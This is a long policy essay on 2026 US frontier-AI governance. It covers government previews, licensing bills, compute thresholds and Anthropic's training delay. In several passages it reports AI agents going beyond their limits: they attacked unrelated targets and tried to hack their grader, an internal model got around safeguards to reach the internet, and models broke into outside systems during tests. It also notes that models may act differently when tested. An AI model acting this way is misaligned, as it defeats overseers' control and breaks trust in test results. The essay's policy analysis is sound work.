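The framework reportedly exempts open models. This looks backwards, because a government can ask a host to withdraw a model, but nobody can recall published weights. The last chance to examine an open model therefore comes before its release. The exemption does have a practical explanation, since most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which would not submit them to the National Security Agency. A month's wait would therefore delay only American developers such as Amazon. Officials could still accept a preview from any American company willing to offer one. The exemption will matter more as open models improve, because models that anyone can download will eventually reach the threshold set for the hosted models of June.

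The stage for early users can also be very short. On 3 September OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, releasing it to a limited set of organisations that day and promising it to ordinary subscribers "over the coming days". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, so the model is an obvious candidate for the classified threshold. In the Lantern example, partners repair about 40 of 1,000 flaws if the stage lasts five days. A developer can use a stage that short to find faults in the product or reassure important customers, but it does very little for defence, whoever chooses the early users. Any useful preparation would have to happen during the government's preview.

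### What a company could lose by refusing

The administration has called nearly every part of this system voluntary. That is legally correct, except for the June directive. A company does not commit an offence by withholding Lantern from the government until the day of its release.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the review scheme is "voluntary" in name only and that the president has taken control of frontier releases "through the functional equivalent of a licensing regime". It says the government sets the standards, decides who gets early access and determines when the public may have a model, all without authority from Congress.

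How serious this charge is depends on what happens to a company that declines. It would lose the chance to learn whether officials regard its model as covered, and perhaps some goodwill with a large customer. Most importantly, it would risk an order like the one of 12 June. Even before the executive order existed, people at the leading laboratories told Axios that they needed to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps" (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026).

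A rough calculation shows how strong the pressure is. Let *q* be the chance that refusing a preview leads to a suspension, and *L* the suspension's expected length in days. If a day offline costs the same before launch as after it, a company that cares only about lost sales should accept a 30-day preview when

*q* × *L* > 30

An 18-day suspension could never meet this condition, so judging by June alone, a company might do better to refuse. But on 12 June nobody had given Anthropic an end date, so it did not know the suspension would last 18 days. A one-in-three chance of 90 days offline is enough to make a company cooperate, as is a one-in-six chance of 180 days.

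In practice the threshold is lower still. The preview may overlap with the developer's own final tests and add only about a week of delay. A suspension after launch breaks products that customers have already built on the model, and some of those customers won't come back. If the preview adds seven days and a day of outage does three times the damage of a day's delay, cooperation is worthwhile once the chance of a 90-day suspension reaches about one in 40.

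Consent under these conditions is real but constrained. A company can refuse, but it must guess the consequences because the government publishes neither its standards nor its reasons. The Center for American Progress claims more than the evidence supports. The administration suspended one company's models and helped choose the first customers for another's, which shows that it can control a release, but not that officials decide every release date. GPT-6 Astra reached the public quickly, and the administration denies that it picks the users.

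The administration could make participation more clearly voluntary without giving up its emergency power. It could promise that declining a preview will never by itself be grounds for an export order, and that any such order will come with written reasons, a review date and an official the company can appeal to. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would replace these informal arrangements with statutory rules.

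### The accord of 29 September

The administration next asked less of the companies than it had in the June order. On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI, and he told federal agencies the same day to use it.

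*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, watch for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure models do not break into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work and that someone fixes the faults they reveal. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should then check the controls again. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company acts on them.

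The accord goes beyond the June order by covering biological and chemical risks, as well as models that a company is still training or using internally, for which a preview of the finished product comes too late. The clause on unintended break-ins is a response to a series of accidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached outside systems during tests.

But under the accord, officials do not see the models, cannot delay their release and have no say over customers. Companies instead hire auditors to examine the models, so a company can still look for a lenient one. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The signatories accepted that turning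 the measures into law might one day make sense.

Days later Trump created a task force to deal with the companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The force soon took a sterner tone than the accord, telling laboratories to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The 120 days end in mid-February 2027 if counted from that report on 16 October.

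The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published deadlines that the six companies had agreed with the task force. The deadlines appear in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
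| 31 December 2026 | Say which technical safety controls it plans, and by when |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying |

Outsiders can check the first three fairly easily, since it will be clear whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators at work, so the other four have more to do before the deadline. The January items are looser, because each company writes its own minimum standards and only has to try to convene its board committee. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

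The dates are also awkward, because an auditor hired in December will have no minimum standards to audit against until the end of January, and those will be the company's own. If the companies agreed on one common set, buyers and regulators could compare the audits and see which developers had fallen short. The accord already commits the signatories to meet regularly and agree on standards, so they could do this at those meetings.

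The companies are still not required to meet any of the deadlines. The Commerce Department withdrew its order against Anthropic's two models in June but kept the power to issue such orders.

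## Licensing developers

An American developer can legally decline a government preview, but under a licensing law it could not go ahead until an authority gave permission.

Several weaker rules look similar. They are easiest to tell apart by asking what happens if the makers of Lantern, the imaginary flaw-finding model, comply and officials never respond.

| Rule | What Lantern's makers must do | If officials never respond |
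|---|---|---|
| Licence | Get permission | The model stays on the shelf |
| Registration | File details with an office | They go ahead |
| Disclosure | Publish safety plans and test results | They go ahead |
| Duty of care | Take reasonable care to prevent harm | They go ahead, but may have to defend their conduct in court |
| Power to recall | Nothing in advance | The model stays on sale |

A scheme's name can mislead readers about whether it is a licence. A "registration" works as a licence if the office can reject the filing. A compulsory test is not a licence if the developer may go ahead whatever the result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework with this kind of test. Developers would have to submit each model to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, but CAISI could not block a release, and developers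 could go ahead if it missed its deadline.

### What the licence covers

A licence can cover a firm, a facility, a training run, a model or a person. A firm's licence resembles a bank's charter. Officials assess the company's managers, security and procedures, and the company can then build several models without seeking approval for each one. This approach needs few resources to run but could miss a dangerous model from a well-managed company.

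Nuclear regulators license each reactor, and an AI regulator could license each data centre. Inspectors can count chips and check locks, but they learn little about what a tenant is training. A licence for a single training run would let officials require protection against theft before any weights exist, but they would have to decide based on forecasts of the model's abilities.

Regulators can base a licence for a finished model on test results, as they do when approving a new drug. But the licence comes too late to prevent misuse inside the laboratory, and the law has to specify when an updated model counts as a new one. If Lantern's makers improve it every month, reviewing each version could take longer than a month.

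None of the bills described below would require AI researchers to hold a personal licence, as doctors and pilots must, although one would bar offenders from the industry.

### The proposals of 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capability and be able to revoke licences. He also proposed independent audits and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. Christina Montgomery of IBM said at the same hearing that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

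In July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues defended the idea more fully in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper gave three reasons why frontier models need special rules: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and developers may not notice them, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is widely used, and models spread quickly through open release, theft or imitation. It therefore called for safety standards, for registration and reporting so that officials could anticipate developments, and for some means of enforcement.

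Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing as one option. They doubted that self-regulation would be enough, and pointed to aviation and medicine as industries where governments require approval. They also worried that rules written too early could slow innovation, favour large companies or fix the wrong standards in law, and they admitted that "frontier model" is hard to define. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which would all have needed licences.

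In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework for a law. Under it, an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses such as face recognition. To keep a licence, a developer would have to test models before deployment, manage risks and report incidents.

Congress did not pass the licensing proposal, and the idea lost support over the next two years. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but not to obtain a licence, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a state bill that would have imposed safety duties without requiring a licence. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

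The laws that passed, in California, New York and Illinois, require disclosure, and Anthropic supported all three. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so a strict law might have imposed pointless work and still missed the real dangers. He now thinks they are clear enough for binding rules.

### The bills of 2025 and 2026

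The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) would go furthest. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it on 23 September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy superintelligence, defined as any system that either exceeds "human cognitive performance" at most kinds of task or could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

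Developers would also have to pause work on less extreme "advanced" systems, those trained with at least 10^25 operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules in place. The bill would then require a licence for the firm and a licence for each model. Companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

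Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, writes that the secretary of the new department could redefine "advanced" AI as the technology changed, and would have complete access to developers' digital and physical infrastructure. The worst offenders could face 20 years in prison, and individual employees could be banned from the industry for ten years. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the plan, compares the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

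The sponsors argue that companies have not kept their promises. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if a model became too capable for its safeguards, and says that none of them had taken meaningful steps to honour these pledges. Anthropic has since held back new models from general release, but on terms it sets itself. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes statements supporting the sponsors from a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind.

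A weakness in the design is that presidents can influence when the pause ends, because they choose whom to nominate and how fast. A president who wanted a long pause could leave the department short of staff, while one who wanted none could fill it quickly and approve lenient rules.

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a milder plan than their earlier framework. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require developers of advanced systems to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and to hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that didn't join could not deploy its system or publish its weights, and would pay at least $1 million a day if it did. Developers would have to take part in the tests but would not have to pass them, so if Lantern did terribly, its makers would receive a formal report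 and could still release it.

The programme is meant to collect evidence for a later decision. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including certification and licensing. The bill applies above 10^26 operations, and the secretary could change the definition only by a rule that Congress approved, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills. Sen. Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, a much broader bill, would place a duty of care on AI developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users. One of its titles has the same headings as the Hawley–Blumenthal programme.

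Senator Mark Warner's bill is closer to registration than to licensing. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), developers would have to register frontier models and give the National Security Agency the weights at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. Another Senate bill would create an AI Safety Board and give it 45 days' access to a model.

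The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House in July, would license the auditors. The largest developers would have to retain licensed "independent verification organizations" to assess how they govern, monitor and reduce risks (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents. Licensing would only partly address the problem of lenient auditors, because an auditor could lose its licence but developers would still choose among the licensed ones.

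Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care, override state AI laws and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the senators had not published the bill's text and still disagreed about who should test the models.

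| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Sanction or means of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 10538 | 10^25 operations, adjustable; superintelligence banned outright | Secretary of a new AI department | Refusal, dissolution, prison, ten-year industry bans |
| Hawley–Blumenthal, 2025 | 10^26 operations | Energy secretary tests, but cannot fail a model | At least $1 million a day for staying out |
| Warner | Ability to do dangerous tasks | NSA receives the model | At least $100,000 a day |
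| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations, adjustable | Commerce under secretary, licensed auditors | Licences for auditors, none for developers |
| Senate draft | Most advanced capabilities | Government, with court review | Blocked release |

Cappelletti thought the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won the majority in November and will take over in January, and Wilkins quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari calling for a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence to top the party's agenda "on day one". It is unclear whether moderate Democrats will support this. Bills also lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce all these proposals. Trump still sees AI as a race that America must win, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A bill like the Senate draft, which began with negotiators from both parties,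 therefore has a better chance than a ban.

### Amodei's aviation model

In June 2026 Amodei proposed regulating frontier models like aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be an agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release if it found the risk unacceptable. To limit abuse, this power would apply only to those four dangers, and the law would protect companies against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

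Under a framework Anthropic published alongside the essay, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and tell the agency about serious security incidents within 15 days, The Decoder reports. Congress would override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict. *Policy on the AI Exponential* would still leave matters such as child safety to the states.

The plan Amodei outlines is weaker than the aviation rules it is modelled on. In the United States, an airliner's design, the individual aircraft and the airline each need a certificate, and the pilots need licences. An airline can't begin flying while any of these applications is pending. Amodei would give the government power to stop a release, but he doesn't say that every release must wait for government approval.

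Aviation regulators also expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can estimate that rate from tests of parts and decades of accident records. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for Lantern. A regulator could check whether it writes working attacks, but would have to use judgement to decide how many are too many.

In November Amodei named five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever better successors without people), and pacing the frontier. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given capability is developed in a country or internationally. A government could apply the first two principles to a finished model. The last two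 restrict development, so enforcing them would require control over training runs or a firm's research, because a licence for finished models would come too late. Amodei still rejects a halt to AI development, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

### Approval in China, duties in Europe

China already requires approval for some public AI services. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China has had to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration if the service could influence public opinion. Officials test the service and can reject the filing, so the requirement works as a deployment licence. The administration had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

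The tests mainly concern what the service will discuss. Under a national standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of acceptable ones. Political content comes first among the standard's categories of risk. A company can train a model and use it internally without this approval.

China granted hundreds of approvals in under 18 months, and its developers stayed within months of the frontier, which answers the objection that licensing would hold developers back too much. But grading answers to a list of questions is much easier than finding out whether Lantern could break into a power company, so licensing that tests for such dangers may be slower. The Chinese system also shows how a government can use AI licences to control speech, a risk that Amodei's limit to four named dangers would reduce.

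The European Union imposes duties on developers but lets them release models without permission. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

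The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give officials much of the control over hosted models that a licence would, without making developers wait for approval. They give officials much less control over open-weight models, so the case for requiring approval before release is strongest for those.

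### Detecting danger before release

The case for licensing holds only if tests can detect danger in advance, a legal threshold can pick out the models that need testing, the regulator is competent to judge those models, and officials can find developers who don't apply for a licence.

Developers can already detect some dangers. Anthropic measured the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview before it gave anyone outside the company access. But a test shows only what testers managed to get the model to do. Users may later get the model to do more with better tools or further training, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

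Critics can also argue that danger depends entirely on circumstances outside the model. Whether Lantern does more good than harm depends on whether defenders get it first and make repairs quickly. No laboratory test can measure that, which supports Montgomery's preference for regulating uses. The best reply is that officials could attach conditions to a licence, approving Lantern for software maintainers at once and for everyone else after six months, much as drug regulators approve a medicine by prescription only.

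Imperfect tests may still be worth using. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year, two of which are too dangerous to release, and the tests catch 80% of dangerous models but wrongly fail 10% of safe ones. In an average year, the tests would stop 1.6 dangerous models and 1.8 safe ones, or about 1.1 safe models for each dangerous one. In the earlier example, vetting Lantern's users turned away 555 honest people for each attacker stopped. The ratio is much better here because one model in ten is dangerous, compared with one user in 10,000.

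Each mistake does far more harm, however, because it keeps a useful model from everybody. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank that opposes the Sanders–Casar bill, stresses the medical advances, scientific research and lower prices that more capable AI could bring. These benefits are a much better argument against a permanent ban than against a test that delays a few models by some weeks. On these figures, the tests also miss one dangerous model every two and a half years, so a licensing authority would still need the power to revoke licences.

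### The problem of thresholds

A law has to specify which models need a licence, and most of the proposals count the operations in the training run. Developers can estimate this in advance. For ordinary language models, a common approximation is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters the model uses for each piece of text, and *D* the number of pieces it trains on. If Lantern uses 200 billion parameters and trains on 20 trillion pieces, *C* is 2.4 × 10^25. Its makers would need a charter under H.R. 10538, but would fall outside the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act.

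The two thresholds cover very different developers. The next table assumes that an H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, rents for $2 an hour and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for cooling and other equipment.

| | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 7 million | 69 million |
| Model's training cost | $14 million | $140 million |
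| Chips needed to finish in 100 days | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| Electrical power | 4 megawatts | 40 megawatts |

Even the lower threshold can miss a strong model. Epoch AI's estimate of 246 million chip-hours for Grok 4 comes to about 3.5 × 10^26 operations on these assumptions. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with about 1% of the computation, which puts it below both thresholds. A regulator that used these thresholds to license models as capable as Grok 4 would have had no authority over Kimi K2.5, which anyone could download.

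Thresholds also go out of date. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 2.1 years. Legislators usually want a threshold that covers every model with a given dangerous ability but applies only to the leading companies, and they have to choose between these aims. To keep covering the ability, they must keep lowering the threshold, which brings in ever smaller developers. If they keep raising it to cover only the leading companies, smaller developers can build models with that ability without a licence.

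Warner's bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines the models it covers by what they can do, not by counting operations. It covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety. This definition targets dangerous capabilities directly, but developers may not know before training whether the law will apply to them, and almost any strong model "could be modified" to meet the definition with enough effort.

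Definitions based on ability can also cover too much. The Sanders–Casar bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. The objection is serious because ordinary models sometimes mislead their users and developers now use AI to improve AI. The definition of superintelligence is also unclear, and its scope depends heavily on whether "human cognitive performance" means that of an average person or of the best specialist. The sponsors seem to have noticed part of the problem, since their early summary covered systems that "match" people across a broad range of tasks,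 while the later text requires a system to beat them in most.

A two-step rule would work better than either kind of definition alone. Officials would use computation to choose which models to examine, and tests to decide which of those need a licence. Developers whose models fall below the computation threshold could face a lighter duty to report surprising abilities. Someone would still have to update the threshold. H.R. 10538 lets one official do so, which is quick but leaves companies exposed to a hostile secretary. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires Congress to agree, which could take longer than the 2.1 years in the example. An agency could instead adjust the threshold each year by public rulemaking, within limits set by Congress and subject to court review.

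### A regulator that can keep up

Amodei himself raises an old objection, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. In AI, most of that information and most of the people who understand it are inside the companies.

Even an expert regulator can have too few staff to examine every model in time. Suppose five companies each submit six models a year and a team needs 45 days to examine one. Two teams could examine about 16 of the 30 models, and four could examine them all. With only two teams, the other 14 models would wait under a true licence, and the queue would grow every year. Under the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology describes, they would go on sale unexamined when the deadline passed. The Institute concludes that such a review restricts releases only in proportion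 to CAISI's capacity.

Four teams is a small number for a government, so this objection is mostly about budgets and salaries. Private testers could help, as in Amodei's plan and the FRONTIER Act, but the Boeing 737 MAX is a reason for caution. American regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work, and 346 people died in two crashes before the regulators grounded the plane. The Institute suggests that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry.

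A competent licensing office must also be fair. It could punish a company for its politics, or become too close to the companies it regulates. In June the Commerce Department used an emergency power to require a licence for two of Anthropic's models, without publishing its reasons. That episode also supports the case for licensing, because a statute with written criteria, deadlines and appeals would have protected Anthropic better than the emergency power did.

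### Finding and punishing evaders

Officials can find very large training runs. A run at 10^26 operations needs tens of thousands of chips at one or a few sites and as much electricity as a small town uses, and only a few companies can supply them. A run at 10^25 is much easier to hide. Its 2,900 chips would fit in an ordinary data centre, and a developer could split the work among several cloud companies. Enforcing the lower threshold would therefore depend on cloud companies knowing their customers and comparing records with one another.

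A penalty must be large enough to matter to the offender. Anthropic spent about $109 million a day on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The Hawley–Blumenthal minimum penalty of $1 million a day is less than 1% of that, and Warner's minimum is less than 0.1%. A court could impose more, but a company might treat the minimum as an ordinary business expense. Fines based on turnover, as in Europe, increase as the company grows.

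Executives would take the threat of prison seriously, but it could make a laboratory less safe. An engineer who discovers that a model has unexpectedly exceeded a legal limit has a strong reason to keep quiet if reporting it could lead to a trial. A law could avoid this by reserving prison for people who deliberately evade the licence and protecting anyone who promptly reports an accident.

Developers abroad are the hardest to reach. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies who in 2023 urged the Senate to create an AI agency, opposes the Sanders–Casar bill partly for this reason. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) writes that he could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but not a permanent ban by one country. Casar told reporters that people in the technology industry had likewise resisted a compulsory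 American pause without an international agreement. If American officials refused Lantern a licence and a Chinese company published an equivalent four months later, attackers would gain the kind of tool that American defenders had been denied.

Supporters can reply that rivals copy leading American companies, so they would take longer to match a dangerous model that those companies could not sell or publish. Export controls also limit the chips those rivals can buy. Both measures would lengthen the delay but not make it permanent. The Sanders–Casar bill reflects this limit by directing the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. The first practical step would be a shared way to verify large training runs, because neither government could otherwise tell whether the other was complying.

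## Restricting the research itself

Refusing to license Lantern's release would not stop its makers from using it to build the next version. Lantern could already be writing training code, running experiments and checking the results for mistakes before anyone outside the company knew it existed.

Anthropic already works this way to some extent. METR estimates that the company now improves its models about twice as fast as before, but this figure is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, so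 research that is harder to measure may have sped up less.

### What a rule on research can forbid

A rule could stop a laboratory from starting a training run, using a new model for capability research, publishing its methods, or letting certain people take part.

| Restriction | Effect on Lantern's makers | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|
| On starting a training run | They cannot begin training Lantern's successor | Run small experiments and refine existing models |
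| On using a new model for capability research | Lantern cannot help design its successor | Do the same research with an older model |
| On publishing methods | They keep the training recipe, or a flaw that Lantern found, to themselves | Use the method or the finding privately |
| On who takes part | Only named staff can use Lantern or see its weights | Continue the work with fewer people |

A ban on large training runs is the easiest restriction for outsiders to check, because such runs are hard to hide. A rule about how staff use a model is much harder to check, and its boundary is unclear. If Lantern repairs a bug in the code that will train its successor, the repair could count as security work or as capability research. Some safety research also makes models more capable. For example, training on human ratings, now a standard way to make chatbots useful, owes much to researchers who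 wanted to make AI safer.

Developers already limit publication for commercial reasons. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and computing power, citing competition as well as safety. Limits on who takes part are also spreading. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter account of Anthropic's recent changes, reports that the company now keeps its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters.

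### Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future models. These steps were in addition to the company's hold on general releases.

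Amodei had explained in September why he wanted to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, but he argued that researchers could now use the extra time well.

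The November delay has a narrower purpose, which is to give Anthropic time to protect its next generation of models from theft of their weights and to improve their alignment. The company decided that these models needed better security and alignment than it could then provide, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September because one of its internal models had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

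Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leaders (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

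The 14-day wait does not apply to safety and security work, so researchers can study a new model for two weeks before anyone uses it to build a better one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and investors. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

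A sceptical reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. It is impossible to tell from the announcement alone, but the company's embedded evaluators could compare its earlier schedule with how it used its chips in December. Amodei calls such evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

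### How much time the restrictions gain

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect of both steps. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

On this estimate, the six-week delay causes only a few days of real postponement, about 6% of its length, because the model assumes that research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's staff can keep testing ideas on a small scale and improving their methods, so the run that starts in January should be better than the one they would have started in November.

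The laboratory can also keep using its old model during the 14-day wait. Suppose a new model lets researchers work 20% faster than the old one. In two weeks with the old model, they would do what would have taken 11.7 days with the new one, so the wait delays the research by 2.3 days. This delay recurs with every new model, so it matters more over time than a single delay would. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model separately and likewise concluded that waits have a limited effect because the previous model is only slightly worse.

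| Restriction | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities (Lifland) | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 126 days |
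| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) | 3.5–5 months |

Lifland's figures for the 14-day wait assume that Anthropic keeps to it for as long as AI is speeding up its own development. His figures for the longer wait assume a start in January 2027 and a new wait for every small improvement, which he calls generous.

The underlying model also relies on guesses about research itself. Two of them, described in *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), are that computing power grows along a fixed path whatever happens to AI, and that the models' "research taste", their judgement about which experiments are worthwhile, improves at a steady, rapid rate. With similar assumptions, ronbodkin's own variant of the model predicts AI that outperforms top experts by June 2027. If the variant assumes that AI improves much more slowly at judging whether a result has real value, the date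 moves to February 2029. This one debatable assumption shifts the forecast by 20 months, far more than any delay in the table, so the estimates are better evidence that the delays are short than of their exact length.

The mathematician Olle Häggström reaches a similar conclusion in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of models separate Anthropic from an AI it can no longer stop. Even if all progress ceased during each 14-day wait, the waits would gain 84 days in total. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do. Lifland's group also wants a pause as soon as possible, but mainly to gain time for an international agreement, because it thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years.

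Amodei rejects a halt because he does not want authoritarian governments to build powerful AI first. In September he wrote that the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* (2026). He now says that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A longer slowdown would therefore require China to slow down too, unless Americans were willing to fall behind.

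Days of delay are a poor measure of the November decision's value. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect the next model from theft, the benefit could be large even though the model arrives almost as soon as it would have otherwise. The forecasts don't measure that benefit, but they do show that a delay in training can't by itself give the rest of society much time to prepare.

### The cryptography that protects the internet

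Restricting publication can protect people who never use AI. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that, in recent months, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography now protecting the internet while testing unreleased models. Both companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding the names of the algorithms, the methods they used and the exact dates of the discoveries.

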